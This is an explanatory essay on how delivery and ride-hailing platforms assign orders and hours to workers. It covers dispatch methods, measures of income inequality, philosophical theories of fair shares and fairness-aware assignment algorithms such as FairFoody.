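# Fairness in how gig platforms assign work and hours to delivery workers and drivers

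## How delivery and ride-hailing apps assign work and hours

Delivery and ride-hailing platforms such as Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and the Chinese company DiDi connect customers with couriers and drivers through a phone app. Many of these couriers and drivers are legally independent contractors, and they are usually paid by the job rather than by the hour. Software now does most of what human dispatchers used to do, and people probably could not handle the work at current volumes. SAPV, Palanivel and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Quantum Optimization Approaches for Rider–Order Assignment*, estimate that DoorDash receives about 7 million orders a day.

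Assignment is the platform's decision about which worker to offer each order or ride. Workers usually earn nothing while waiting for a job, so their income depends heavily on a long series of these decisions, each made in seconds. The platform also has some control over who is allowed to be online.

### From order to offer

The platform first forecasts how many orders each district will produce in the coming minutes and hours. *Spatio-Temporal Demand Prediction for Food Delivery Using Attention-Driven Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists the uses of such a forecast: deciding how many couriers should be active, moving idle couriers towards busy areas, grouping orders that fit together, and holding a courier back for an order that will probably come soon.

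When a customer orders a meal through DoorDash, the restaurant receives the order and the logistics system starts looking for a courier at the same time, as the data scientist Raghav Ramesh explained in Software Engineering Daily's *Inside DoorDash*. The system must estimate how long the kitchen will take and how long each courier would take to reach the restaurant. The food leaves once it is ready and the courier has arrived. If the kitchen needs 12 minutes, the courier arrives after 5 and the ride to the customer takes 10, delivery takes 22 minutes, and the courier spends 7 of them waiting at the restaurant. A platform that underestimates kitchen times therefore makes couriers lose time waiting. DoorDash engineers have described replacing a fixed rule, which needed a hand-drawn zone around each restaurant, with a system that chooses when to release each order, to reduce couriers' waiting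 time without harming food quality.

The platform then lists candidates, normally only workers within some radius of the pick-up point. It sets this limit partly because long pick-ups can worsen a shortage of drivers. When few drivers are free, the nearest may be far away. The long drive to the passenger keeps that driver unavailable for longer, which leaves even fewer drivers free and makes the next pick-up longer. Researchers call this a "wild goose chase", and *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025) shows in a mathematical model that a market can settle into it and that a well-chosen radius prevents it.

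The system then scores each possible pairing. In *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II*, which several Lyft employees co-wrote, Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues (2026) say Lyft's score depends mainly on predicted pick-up time, trip length, pay and how busy the driver has been. For food delivery, SAPV and colleagues minimise the sum of the distance to the restaurant, the delivery time after pick-up, any waiting at the restaurant and a penalty for uneven workloads. Limits also apply, such as the number of orders one courier may carry and the promised delivery time.

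Platforms usually collect orders for a short interval and match the whole batch together, rather than matching each order as it arrives. Lyft matches a batch every few seconds. Suppose an order comes in from a restaurant 3 minutes from courier X and 4 minutes from courier Y. Ten seconds later, another comes in from a restaurant 1 minute from X and 12 minutes from Y. Matching each order on arrival sends X to the first restaurant and Y to the second, for 3 + 12 = 15 minutes of travel. Matching the two as a batch sends Y to the first and X to the second, which reduces the total to 4 + 1 = 5 minutes.

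The chosen driver sees an offer and has perhaps ten or twenty seconds to respond. At Lyft, a driver can have only one open offer at a time. If the driver refuses or doesn't respond in time, the ride goes back into the pool for a later cycle.

The effect of a refusal on later offers is harder to determine. The driver loses the seconds the offer was open and may also be less likely to get later offers, because many systems predict who will accept. In the simulations by Ekbatani and colleagues, the standard method multiplies each pairing's score by the driver's estimated probability of accepting. A nearby driver with a score of 0.8 who accepts 30% of offers ends up with 0.24, so the offer goes to a more distant driver with a score of 0.5 who accepts 90% and ends up with 0.45. This can happen even if nobody meant to punish the nearby driver. A platform can avoid it by using one acceptance rate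 for all drivers, which Ekbatani and colleagues mention as an option "for fairness or simplicity". Other platforms openly include a worker's record in a priority score, which moves the worker up or down the queue.

These mechanisms look alike to workers. In *The Case for Regulating App-Based Work*, Dumesnil (2026) describes delivering food part-time in the United States for several months from November 2024. After refusing a low-paying offer, Dumesnil often waited 15 to 20 minutes for the next one. The app tracked the acceptance rate, but Dumesnil had no way to check whether the refusal had caused the wait or it was an ordinary quiet spell.

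Assigning work relies on prediction at nearly every step. DoorDash slides from 2018 describe a system in which machine learning forecasts supply and demand, travel times and preparation times, and helps decide when to assign orders. Conventional optimisation then uses these forecasts to find the best matching. If a forecast is wrong, a matching that is optimal for its inputs can still leave a courier waiting outside a kitchen that is running late.

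### Assigning, offering in turn and broadcasting

Platforms differ in how much say workers have in the final assignment. Under central assignment, the platform picks a worker, who generally cannot decline without a penalty. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *The Design of Centralized Matching Systems on Two-Sided Platforms* that Grab, a Singapore-based platform, works this way, as does DiDi for short trips.

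Under sequential offering, the platform offers a job to one worker at a time and moves on after each refusal. Ma, Ma and Romero (2026), in *Sequential Offering in On-Demand Platforms*, note widespread reports of acceptance rates below 10% now that apps show the pay in advance, and add that platforms often raise the pay after each refusal. The job can then go to a worse-placed courier at a higher price, as when the best-placed courier refuses 5 dollars and the next accepts 10.

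Ma and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of assumptions about what workers will accept, a platform maximises the combined gain to itself and its workers by asking the best-placed courier first and adjusting the pay rather than the order. Each offer should equal the value of the job minus the average combined gain from continuing with the remaining workers. Suppose a job is worth £10 and two couriers are equally close, each with a private minimum that is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and £10. The platform should offer the last courier the full £10, which that courier always accepts, for an average combined gain of £5. It should therefore offer the first courier £10 − £5 = £5. Two equally well-placed couriers can thus be offered £5 and £10 for the same job, depending on their place in the queue.

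Broadcasting sends a job to several workers at once, so the platform needs a rule for choosing among those who accept. In *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I*, Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues (2026) compare giving the ride to the first driver who accepts with waiting for all the responses and giving it to the best-scoring driver who accepted. The rule affects who gets work. Suppose a near driver has a score of 1 and accepts half of all offers, a distant driver has a score of 0.2 and accepts 90%, and both respond equally quickly. If both are offered every ride, the near driver gets roughly a quarter of the rides under the first rule and half under the second.

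| Who gets the offer, and who gets the ride | Near driver's chance of the ride | Distant driver's chance of the ride | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near driver only | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Both, first to accept | 27.5% | 67.5% | 0.41 |
| Both, best of those who accept | 50% | 45% | 0.59 |

Under the first-to-accept rule, adding the distant driver makes the ride more likely to be accepted but makes the expected match worse. Waiting for drivers to respond and then choosing the best match avoids this, but it adds some delay and means that some drivers accept a ride and then do not get it.

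Broadcasting was slightly faster in the Lyft simulations, which covered 25 minutes of weekday traffic in one American metropolitan area. The average time from request to match was about 39 seconds when up to three drivers received the offer and the first to accept won, compared with about 43 seconds when offers went to one driver at a time. Broadcasting also produced more matches. However, the simulations hold drivers' behaviour fixed, and rewarding the fastest response gives drivers a reason to accept before they have read the offer.

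A platform can also assign rides in two ways at once. Sun, Teunter and colleagues (2020) report in *Taxi-hailing platforms* that DiDi has one channel that notifies several drivers and gives the ride to the first to respond, and another that assigns the nearest driver. In their model, it is usually best to send relatively few rides to the first-to-respond channel, because too many would draw drivers away from the other channel and leave its passengers with very long waits.

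### Choice or assignment: the Singapore taxi study

The most direct evidence on whether workers are better off choosing their jobs comes from Singapore. Zhang and colleagues worked with a leading taxi operator that broadcast each booking to several nearby drivers, who saw the details and decided whether to bid. The records are fairly old, ending on 9 April 2017, the day before a flat fare came in (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, *Replication Instructions*).

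From these trips and the taxis' GPS traces, they estimated a model of how riders and drivers make choices. Riders choose between hailing a taxi on the street, booking one and travelling some other way. Drivers consider which fares are likely to follow. A fare to a business district at five o'clock probably brings a good trip back, while a fare to a remote industrial area may not. The researchers then replaced bidding with automatic assignment in the model and let riders and drivers adjust their choices.

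Average driver earnings rose when assignment replaced bidding. Under bidding, drivers had turned down ordinary trips in the hope of better ones and spent much of the shift without passengers. Under assignment, they could not choose their trips, but they completed enough additional ones to make up for it. These additional trips accounted for the whole gain when demand was held fixed. When riders could respond to the more reliable service, more of them booked and earnings rose further. Riders benefited whether or not demand was fixed.

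The gains did not reach everyone equally. Miao, Chu and Zhang found in *Bidding or Allocation?*, an earlier version of the work, that assignment would draw drivers towards bookings and leave more people on the street without a taxi. No operator made the switch, so the result depends on how accurately the model predicts drivers' behaviour. It also concerns average earnings in a dense city. Drivers also refuse jobs so they can finish near home or avoid places that feel unsafe, and a rise in earnings does not measure how much they value being able to do so.

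Two other findings seem to point the other way but don't contradict the Singapore result, which remains the better guide to average earnings. *Mobile Hailing Technology and Taxi Driving Behaviors* (Wang, Wu and Zhu, 2019) followed 2,106 Beijing taxi drivers whose apps showed the destination before they accepted a ride. Adopting an app was associated with 6.8% higher hourly earnings, or about 750 yuan a month. But the comparison is with driving without the app, and part of the gain may come from less cruising for passengers. *Ride Acceptance Behaviour Investigation of Ride-sourcing Drivers Through Agent-based Simulation* (Ghasemi, Ashkrof and Kucharski, 2023) simulated drivers on the roads of Delft in the Netherlands. Those who used a decision model to choose rides earned more, and more equally, than those who accepted at random. Random acceptance is a weak comparison, because a central system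 doesn't assign rides at random.

### Free log-in and shift booking

The apps offer work only to workers who are online. Under free log-in, workers decide when and where to work, and can accept or decline each offer. *Ride Acceptance Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers* (2021) treats this freedom as a limit on the platform's control. It can also lower workers' earnings, because nothing stops too many of them from logging in at once. If customers place 40 orders an hour and each order pays the courier £5, ten couriers average £20 an hour and twenty average £10. The platform may welcome the extra ten, because they shorten pick-up times and it pays them nothing while they wait.

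Shift booking deals with this by making workers reserve hours in advance. The platform forecasts demand, decides how many couriers it needs in each district and hour, and opens that number of places. With 12 places in the same hour, the couriers who get them average £16.67 each, and the other eight of the twenty do not work. A priority score often determines who may book first, so inequality can arise before any orders come in. A platform can also use a log-in restriction, which keeps log-in free in principle but stops more workers from going online once the platform judges that enough are working.

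### Measuring time and income

Comparisons of these systems can give different results depending on the measure used. Logged-in time is all the time a worker is on the app and available, including unpaid waiting. Standby time is the part spent waiting for a job. A courier who is online from 6 p.m. to 10 p.m. and spends 150 minutes on jobs has 240 minutes of logged-in time and 90 minutes of standby time.

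Utilisation is the share of logged-in time that a worker spends on jobs, including travel to the pick-up. A courier who is logged in for 240 minutes and spends 150 of them on jobs has a utilisation of 150 / 240 = 62.5%. Hourly income is earnings divided by logged-in time. If the courier earned £48 in those four hours, their hourly income is £48 / 4 = £12 before costs such as fuel.

Dividing the same £48 by the 2.5 hours on jobs gives £19.20. Income per hour on jobs multiplied by utilisation gives hourly income (£19.20 × 0.625 = £12), so hourly income can fall even if a platform keeps pay per job constant, because more workers are waiting. Oxford researchers put the average hourly pay of Uber's UK drivers at £29.46 by Uber's definition and £15.98 with waiting time included, according to GPA's *[UK] Uber drivers’ earnings cut after changes to ‘dynamic pricing’ algorithm*, though Uber did not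 recognise the figures.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality within a group. It is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person in a large group earns everything. For $n$ workers with incomes $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and average income $\bar{x}$,

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

If three couriers have hourly incomes of £8, £12 and £16, the gaps between them are £4, £4 and £8, which add up to £16. The formula counts each gap twice, so $G = 32 / (2 \times 9 \times 12) \approx 0.15$. In a group of $n$ workers, $G$ can be at most $1 - 1/n$, which makes small groups look more equal than they are.

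### Two couriers and four orders

The restaurants in a small district together receive four orders an hour, 15 minutes apart, and each order pays the courier £5. Courier A waits 2 minutes from the restaurants and courier B waits 6 minutes away. Both are online for the full hour. Every delivery takes 8 minutes after pick-up, and A is always back at that waiting spot before the next order.

If the platform sends the nearest courier, A gets all four orders and earns £20, while B gets nothing. The Gini coefficient of their earnings is then 0.5, the maximum for two people. If the platform alternates between them, each earns £10 and the coefficient is 0, but the average pick-up takes 4 minutes instead of 2.

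No one intended the first result. The rule does not refer to A or B, but a four-minute difference sends every order to A. DoorDash engineers have said that their dispatch system aims to make offers efficiently, so that couriers can maximise their earning opportunities, and to deliver fast and on time. A system could do well on both goals and still leave B without orders all evening.

Whether the 2 extra minutes delay customers depends on how long the food takes to prepare. If the food is ready when the order comes in, half of the customers wait 4 minutes longer. If every kitchen needs at least 6 minutes, the food leaves at the same time whoever collects it, so alternating doesn't make customers wait longer.

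There are also settings in between. The workload penalty in the formula of SAPV and colleagues squares each courier's running total of orders, adds the squares, and multiplies the sum by a weight, δ. When A is already $k$ orders ahead, giving A the next order adds $2\delta k$ more to the penalty than giving it to B. If the formula otherwise counts only minutes to pick-up, B gets the order once $2\delta k$ exceeds the 4 minutes that A would save. With δ below two-thirds, A still takes all four orders. Between two-thirds and 2, A takes three and B takes one. Above 2, they get two each. The platform has to choose δ, and leaving out the penalty is the same as setting δ to zero.

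Even under the equal split, the couriers earn different amounts per hour spent on jobs. Each earns £10 for an hour online, but A spends 20 minutes of that hour on jobs and B spends 28, because B has further to ride each time. A therefore earns £30 per hour on jobs and B about £21.

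## What counts as a fair share of the work

Alternating orders between two couriers gives each £10 for an hour online. This looks fair partly because both were online for the same hour. When workers log different hours, use different vehicles or turn down different jobs, it is less clear what a platform should equalise.

In *FairFoody*, a paper on food delivery in India, Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2022) consider three principles from moral philosophy: equal income for everyone, priority for the lowest earner, and income in proportion to time worked. They adopt the third, and many arguments about fair assignment concern how defensible it is.

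### Equal income, the lowest earner and time worked

The case for equal income rests on the idea that people are moral equals. Gupta and colleagues suggest that equal income would require a platform to pool its delivery fees and share them equally, which they consider unworkable for gig work. Even so, *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (2023) defines fairness to drivers as similar incomes for all. One argument for this is that income has diminishing returns, as Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019) mention in *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*. An extra £10 usually matters more to a driver who has earned £50 than to one who has earned £500.

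The main objection to equal income is that it ignores hours worked. Suppose three couriers share £600 in a week and work 10, 20 and 30 hours. If each receives £200, their hourly pay is £20, £10 and £6.67, and the third courier earns nothing extra for working 20 hours more than the first.

The idea of giving priority to the lowest earner comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle accepts an inequality only if it benefits the people who are worst off. Gupta and colleagues turn this into a rule that gives each new order to the courier with the lowest income so far. They object that the rule ignores hours worked. If one courier has earned £360 in 30 hours and another £60 in 5 hours, both have made £12 an hour, but the second courier gets every new order until their total income catches up or they log off.

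Under proportionality, hourly income should be the same for everyone. If worker $i$ earns $E_i$ in logged-in time $T_i$, then for any two workers

$$\frac{E_i}{T_i} = \frac{E_j}{T_j}.$$

The three couriers would then get £100, £200 and £300, or £10 an hour each. If all three had logged the same hours, equal income and proportionality would give the same result.

To apply this to food delivery, Gupta and colleagues define a courier's hourly income as

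$$\text{inc} = \frac{w_1 \times \text{driving time} + w_2 \times \text{waiting at restaurants}}{\text{available time}}.$$

The company sets the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and driving usually has the higher weight. In the paper's example, a courier is available for 25 minutes, drives for 13 of them, waits at restaurants for 2 and is on standby for the other 10. Standby time adds nothing to the numerator, so with weights of 1 for driving and 0.8 for waiting, the result is (13 + 1.6) / 25 = 0.584. This is the courier's pay as a fraction of what they would earn by driving for all 25 minutes. If driving earned 30p a minute, this courier would make about £10.50 an hour.

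The formula bases income on minutes spent on orders, while many platforms pay per job, which can change who seems to be ahead. Couriers A and B earned the same when they took alternate orders, but under the formula A's hourly income is 20/60 = 0.33 and B's is 28/60 = 0.47. A platform using the formula would therefore send A more orders to make up for B's longer rides.

Proportionality also sets no minimum. If every courier earns £3 an hour, the shares are proportional. Some philosophers hold that an arrangement is unjust when some people do not have enough, whatever the gaps between them. This is a practical concern in India. Gupta and colleagues report that in 2021 the non-profit Fairwork found no food delivery platform there that guaranteed couriers the local minimum wage.

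### Where the summaries simplify Rawls and Dworkin

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* explains that Rawls applied the difference principle to the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions, and only indirectly to particular outcomes. He did not intend it for single orders. Some philosophers do apply it directly to outcomes, but even then it doesn't mean giving the next job to the lowest earner.

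Suppose that under one set of rules two couriers each earn £10 an hour. Under another, deliveries are faster, customers order more, and the couriers earn £16 and £11. The difference principle favours the second set of rules, because the lower earner gets £11 instead of £10. A lowest-earner-first rule is meant to close the gap and could return both couriers to £10. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, provides some evidence of this trade-off. It reports an experiment in which serving the worst-off driver first made incomes almost equal but gave customers the worst service of the methods compared.

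Kumar and Narayanan (2026) stay closer to Rawls in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, a study of Indian gig work based partly on interviews with 16 workers. They use his difference principle to ask whether an arrangement as a whole improves the position of the least advantaged workers.

The objection about hours is also weaker against Rawls than against the lowest-earner-first rule, because Rawls later proposed counting leisure among the goods to be shared. A courier who chooses to work 5 hours earns little from the platform but has a lot of leisure, so would not automatically count as worst off.

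Gupta and colleagues attribute proportionality to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and to luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust when they come from luck and acceptable when they come from choice. The attribution to Dworkin is loose. His theory has luck egalitarian features, but he explicitly denied being a luck egalitarian (Knight, 2013, *Luck Egalitarianism*), and he never proposed that everyone should earn the same per hour.

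Dworkin distinguished between two kinds of luck. Option luck is "how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", where the person should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. Brute luck covers other risks. A courier who waits outside a stadium hoping for orders after a match, and gets none, has bad option luck. If a burst water main closes the road to the restaurants, the couriers stuck behind the closure have bad brute luck.

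Dworkin would let the first courier's loss stand, provided everyone started with a fair share of resources. The philosopher Shlomi Segall describes an opposing view, on which unequal results from gambles are as unjust as any other inequality due to luck. Peter Vallentyne, another philosopher, thinks justice permits taxing good luck to compensate for bad luck, if people know the rules beforehand. On his view, a platform could reasonably even out the results of waiting in different places, but it ought to announce this before couriers decide where to wait.

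Proportionality removes some inequalities that Dworkin would accept and leaves in place others that he would want to correct. According to *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), a review of a book on his theory, he would accept differences that arise because some people choose to work in more profitable ways. On this view, a courier who gives up every Saturday night to work when demand is highest might fairly earn more per hour than one who prefers quiet mornings. If illness limits a courier to 10 hours a week, equal hourly pay under proportionality does nothing about the lost hours. Dworkin would compensate for this kind of bad luck, at the level of insurance that people would have bought had they all faced the same risk.

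### Four hard cases

If two couriers are each online for 4 hours and each get 12 offers of £5, one who accepts them all earns £15 an hour, while one who accepts half earns £7.50. To equalise their hourly incomes, the platform would have to make the second courier twice as many offers. This seems unfair to the first, because the second courier earns less by choosing to refuse offers.

However, how freely a worker can refuse an offer depends on the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a farmer who must choose between a 75% risk of losing a crop to cold and a 70% risk of losing it to flooding. A loss would still be mostly brute luck, even though the farmer chose which risk to take. A courier is in a similar position if nearly all their offers pay badly or are in places that feel unsafe. A reasonable compromise would be for platforms to equalise the value of acceptable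 offers per logged-in hour, and let incomes differ if workers refuse them.

Dworkin also thought that people should bear the consequences of their choices in proportion to the burden those choices place on others. One refusal typically delays an order by only seconds. If the 15-to-20-minute waits Dumesnil described were a response to refusals, the penalty was far longer than the delay each refusal caused.

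When one courier rides a bicycle and another a scooter, the platform may be unable to equalise their hourly income by giving the slower courier more work. Suppose a cyclist can complete two £5 orders an hour and a scooter rider three. Even if the cyclist is always busy, their incomes match only if the scooter rider sits idle for 20 minutes of every hour. The gap may also be smaller after running costs. If the scooter costs £3 an hour to run, its rider keeps £12, compared with the cyclist's £10.

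Cycling is a choice for someone who could use a scooter but prefers not to, but it is closer to brute luck for someone who cannot afford a scooter or has a medical condition that rules it out. The FairFoody formula does not reflect the difference in speed. Both couriers score 1 because both are riding for the whole hour, even though the faster one earns 50% more under pay per order.

When a courier is logged in to two apps, it is hard to decide which hours each platform should count. Suppose the courier is online for 4 hours, earns £20 on the first app, and spends 2 of those hours on jobs for the second, which pays £40. The courier makes £15 an hour overall, but if the first platform divides its £20 by all 4 hours, it gets £5 an hour. A proportional rule would then send this courier extra orders at the expense of those who use only one app. If the first platform counted only the 2 hours in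 which the courier could have taken its orders, it would get £10 an hour.

Using two apps is mostly a choice, although workers may do it because neither app offers enough work, and being able to join a second platform is partly luck. Either way, the time a courier spends on another app's jobs should not count as available time, because the courier cannot take orders then. The platform can exclude that time only if workers pause the app or it has some other way of knowing they are busy.

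A courier who lives far from the restaurants has some choice too, though rents may limit where they can live. Couriers can usually travel to a busy area before logging in, which is similar to an unpaid commute, and those who wait at home risk getting few orders. But the platform decides whether to restrict couriers to a zone or send them to the edge of the city without a job on the way back. Workers have complained to Fairwork about both practices.

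Under Dworkin's insurance test, couriers A and B would choose a rule before knowing which of them will be near the restaurants. The nearest-courier rule would give each an even chance of £20 or nothing, while alternating would give each £10 for certain. Most people who depend on the money would probably choose the £10, at least if the extra minutes did not drive customers away.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that sorting luck from choice in this way, as luck egalitarians do, requires intrusive and demeaning judgements about how responsibly people have behaved. She was writing about the state, but the same worry applies to a company that asks why a courier refused a job or does not own a scooter. Anderson also pointed to people who earn little because they care for children or sick relatives, and whose low pay seems to count as simply a choice under the theory. Defenders reply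 that an unequal division of care is itself bad luck, and that the harm done by intrusive questions is a reason not to ask them.

Logged-in time avoids most of these questions because a platform can measure it without knowing anything about a worker's private life, and this is probably the best argument for using it. The platform must still correct for refused offers and for time spent on other apps, and logged-in time doesn't show whether a courier works short hours by preference or for lack of an alternative.

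### Where the inequality comes from

How much these distinctions matter depends on why workers' incomes differ in practice. Gupta and colleagues analysed six days of records, Wednesday to Monday, that a major delivery platform supplied for three large Indian cities. They calculated what each courier would have earned if FoodMatch, an assignment method that minimises delivery time, had assigned the real orders, so their income figures are simulated rather than taken from the platform's payroll.

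Gupta and colleagues report that the top 10% of couriers received half of the total pay and the bottom 60% received a tenth. Any distribution with those shares has a Gini coefficient of at least 0.61. The coefficient for hourly income was between 0.51 and 0.56 in the three cities. Differences in hours therefore seem to explain some of the inequality, but most of it remains.

The time of day explained little of the earnings gap. The top and bottom quarters of earners were about equally active at lunch and dinner, except in the smallest city, where the bottom quarter worked more at lunchtime. The groups differed most clearly in where they worked. In one city the top earners mostly delivered in the west, where there were more orders, and the bottom earners were more active in the east. The researchers also compared where the two groups were when they received orders, on a scale from 0 for identical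 locations to 1 for no overlap, and found values between 0.39 and 0.54.

The maps do not show why couriers were in those areas. Some may have preferred them, and others may have just finished a delivery there. The simulated workloads are also extreme. Over the six days, a courier at the 25th percentile delivered 12 or 13 orders and one at the 95th delivered between 205 and 264, or up to 44 a day. Real couriers might stop working or refuse orders well before that, so the figures are better evidence of what a method built for speed does than of what these couriers earned.

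Large gaps can arise even if workers do not differ. Bokányi and Hannák (2020), in *Understanding Inequalities in Ride-Hailing Services Through Simulations*, simulated a 40-hour week for identical drivers on a grid of streets. Each passenger got the nearest free car within a kilometre, and drivers waited wherever their last trip ended. The researchers varied the number of cars per square kilometre and the level of demand, which they measured as the distance passengers wanted to travel divided by the distance the cars could cover.

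| Cars per square kilometre | Gini coefficient, lowest demand | Gini coefficient, demand at 60% of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

When demand was high, nearly everyone was busy and incomes were almost equal. When demand was low, drivers on the outskirts seldom got a passenger because there was nearly always another car closer to the centre, and adding cars made this worse. Free log-in can therefore widen the gaps between workers' incomes, as well as lower the average, if too many workers go online.

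The layout of the city also mattered. When most trips ran outwards from the centre, as they might in the evening, the Gini coefficient was still 0.38 with demand at 60% of capacity. In this case, driving back to the centre after each trip made incomes more equal and raised average income by almost 200%. When trips started and ended in the same areas, waiting in place was fairer. Drivers would need to know the overall pattern of trips to choose well, and Bokányi and Hannák point out that they do not have this information. This makes it harder to hold drivers responsible for choosing a bad place to wait.

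The simulation leaves out surge pricing, real roads and differences in skill, so it shows that chance and position can produce inequality but not how much they produce in any actual city. Sühr and colleagues studied a real taxi platform in a large Asian city, using records of 231,268 jobs by 1,462 drivers over a month in 2016. They confirmed that the platform sent the nearest available taxi. The supply of drivers far exceeded demand, and utilisation was about 20%. The lower-earning half of the drivers received 28% of the income, and the lowest tenth made almost nothing. These are shares of total income, so some of the inequality may reflect differences in hours worked.

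Sühr and colleagues found no connection between where drivers were and how many jobs were available. This seems to conflict with the Indian results, possibly because restaurants stay in the same place, while taxi passengers take drivers all over the city. Either way, area does not explain unequal earnings on these platforms in general.

In Chicago, *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) found that drivers who work mainly in the late evening or overnight earn more per trip and per hour than daytime drivers. The public trip records do not identify drivers, so the researchers approximated individual work patterns. If the finding is right, part of the inequality in drivers' earnings there is extra pay for working unpopular hours. Dworkin would probably accept that difference, but a strictly proportional rule would remove it.

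*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) found that 93 of 114 UK Uber drivers earned less per hour after the company began to set pay separately for each trip, and 21 earned more. In India, *Forced volatility* (2026) found that hourly earnings varied widely among riders who deliver groceries within minutes, but it had only 23 weekly records. Some riders believed that the platform pays newcomers more and that earnings then decline. Workers whom Kumar and Narayanan interviewed similarly suspected that the apps favour new joiners or people who work long hours. These are workers' perceptions, and neither study had access to the platforms' rules.

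### Over what period should shares even out?

Two couriers cannot share a single order, so any standard of equal shares has to apply over time. Sühr and colleagues propose weeks or months, so that a driver who does badly on Monday can catch up later and the platform does not have to send a distant car just to make one match fair. Gupta and colleagues also assess fairness over a longer period, which they say serves workers who spend a lot of time on the platform and depend on it for a living.

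Waiting for luck to even out is less promising. In Bokányi and Hannák's model, the gaps would eventually disappear because the drivers are identical, though this could take a long time. In the Asian taxi data, inequality was lowest on day 8 and then grew until the end of the month. Real drivers may differ in lasting ways that the model leaves out, such as their hours and habits, and the resulting gaps would not even out over a longer period.

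For workers who depend on the income, a week seems a better period than a month for judging fairness, because they have bills to pay in the meantime. Bokányi and Hannák chose a week because drivers face regular fees and payments and tend to work towards daily or weekly targets. A courier who works the same hours each week but makes £6 an hour in the first and £18 in the second averages £12, yet may not be able to pay the rent after the first week. Bokányi and Hannák warn that such swings can lead drivers to work unsafe overtime or quit.

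It works less well for people with short hours. Suppose each courier receives an average of two orders an hour, arriving at random, and each order pays £5. Over 40 hours a courier can expect 80 orders, with a standard deviation of about 9, so hourly income is typically within about £1.10 of £10. Over 3 hours the courier can expect 6 orders, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so hourly income can easily be £4 higher or lower than £10. A platform could compare workers over the same number of logged-in hours instead of the same number of days, but someone who works 3 hours a week would need more than three months to reach 40 hours.

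## Assignment methods designed to even out earnings

A platform that wants hourly incomes to even out over a week or a month must build that aim into the rule that assigns each job. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this since 2019. Most tested their methods by replaying old orders on a computer, which shows what a rule would do if workers kept behaving as before.

### Two-sided fairness in ride-hailing

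Sühr and colleagues, who found large income gaps among taxi drivers in an Asian city, also designed methods to reduce them. They aim for what they call two-sided fairness, which means evening out drivers' incomes while spreading any extra waiting fairly among passengers. They measure a driver's gain from a ride in effective kilometres, the length of the trip minus the distance to the passenger. For an 8 km trip, a driver 1 km from the passenger gains 7 km and a driver 3 km away gains 5 km. The passenger also prefers the nearer driver, so the two sides' interests partly coincide.

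In an experiment by Sühr and colleagues, the lowest-earner-first rule served passengers worst. It ignores distance, so a driver can lose much of the gain on a long drive to the passenger. The researchers warn that a naive attempt at fairness can reduce both total income and equality. Weighing drivers' and passengers' interests together worked better. *Fairness in Ranking* reports that this improved both income equality and waiting times, because drivers happened to end up in better positions for later requests. The method does not forecast demand, so another city might not see the same benefit.

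In *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality*, Bokányi and Hannák (2019) added a fairness rule to the matching in their simulated cities and examined how much revenue the rule cost.

### FairFoody and the gap between top and bottom

FairFoody, a method by Gupta and colleagues, gives orders to couriers who have earned little, even when they are further from the restaurant. A courier who travels further may still arrive before the food is ready, whereas a taxi passenger always waits longer for a car that comes from further away. In the Indian data that Gupta and colleagues used, meals took between 8 and 10 minutes to prepare on average.

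FairFoody looks for the assignment $A$ of orders to couriers that minimises the gap between the highest and the lowest hourly income:

$$\min_A \left[\max_v \text{inc}(v) - \min_v \text{inc}(v)\right].$$

Here inc is the number of paid minutes per available minute, with a lower weight for waiting at restaurants. To protect customers, an order $o$ may go only to a courier within $\Gamma$ times the distance of the nearest one:

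$$\text{dist}(o, A(o)) \le \Gamma \times \text{dist}(o, \text{nearest courier}), \qquad \Gamma > 1.$$

In the earlier example, courier A is 2 minutes from the restaurants and courier B is 6 minutes away. If they ride at the same speed, B is eligible only when 6 ≤ 2Γ, so Γ must be at least 3. At Γ = 2.9, A still gets all four orders, however little B has earned. The limit also allows longer distances where couriers are scarce. With Γ = 3, an order can go to a courier up to 600 metres away if the nearest is 200 metres away, and up to 9 km away if the nearest is 3 km away.

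Gupta and colleagues prove that no efficient method can always find the smallest gap unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Suppose two couriers are online for the same time and share four orders that pay £2, £3, £5 and £6. They can earn the same only if some of the orders add up to £8, half of the total, as £2 + £6 and £3 + £5 do. If the orders instead pay £2, £3, £4 and £7, no selection adds up to £8, and the smallest possible gap is £2. A method that always found the smallest gap would therefore also solve this version of subset sum, which is known to be hard.

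Settling for an approximation doesn't help. A method that guaranteed a gap of at most ten times the minimum would have to return zero whenever zero is possible, so it would still have to determine whether zero is possible. But the theorem only concerns guarantees that hold in every case. A platform doesn't need a gap of exactly zero, and a method without any guarantee can still come close most of the time.

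As a shortcut, FairFoody collects orders for 3 minutes and bundles some of them if there are more than 80 orders for every 100 available couriers. For each permitted pairing of a courier with an order or bundle, it calculates the courier's hourly income after the delivery and subtracts the lowest current income of any courier. A standard algorithm then finds the set of pairings with the smallest total difference.

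Suppose courier C has been paid for 30 of 100 minutes online and courier D for 60 of 100, and C's hourly income of 0.3 is the lowest of any courier. A 20-minute order, with every minute paid, would raise C's income to 50/120 = 0.42 or D's to 80/120 = 0.67. Subtracting the lowest current income, 0.3, gives a score of 0.12 for C and 0.37 for D. C gets the order because the lower score wins.

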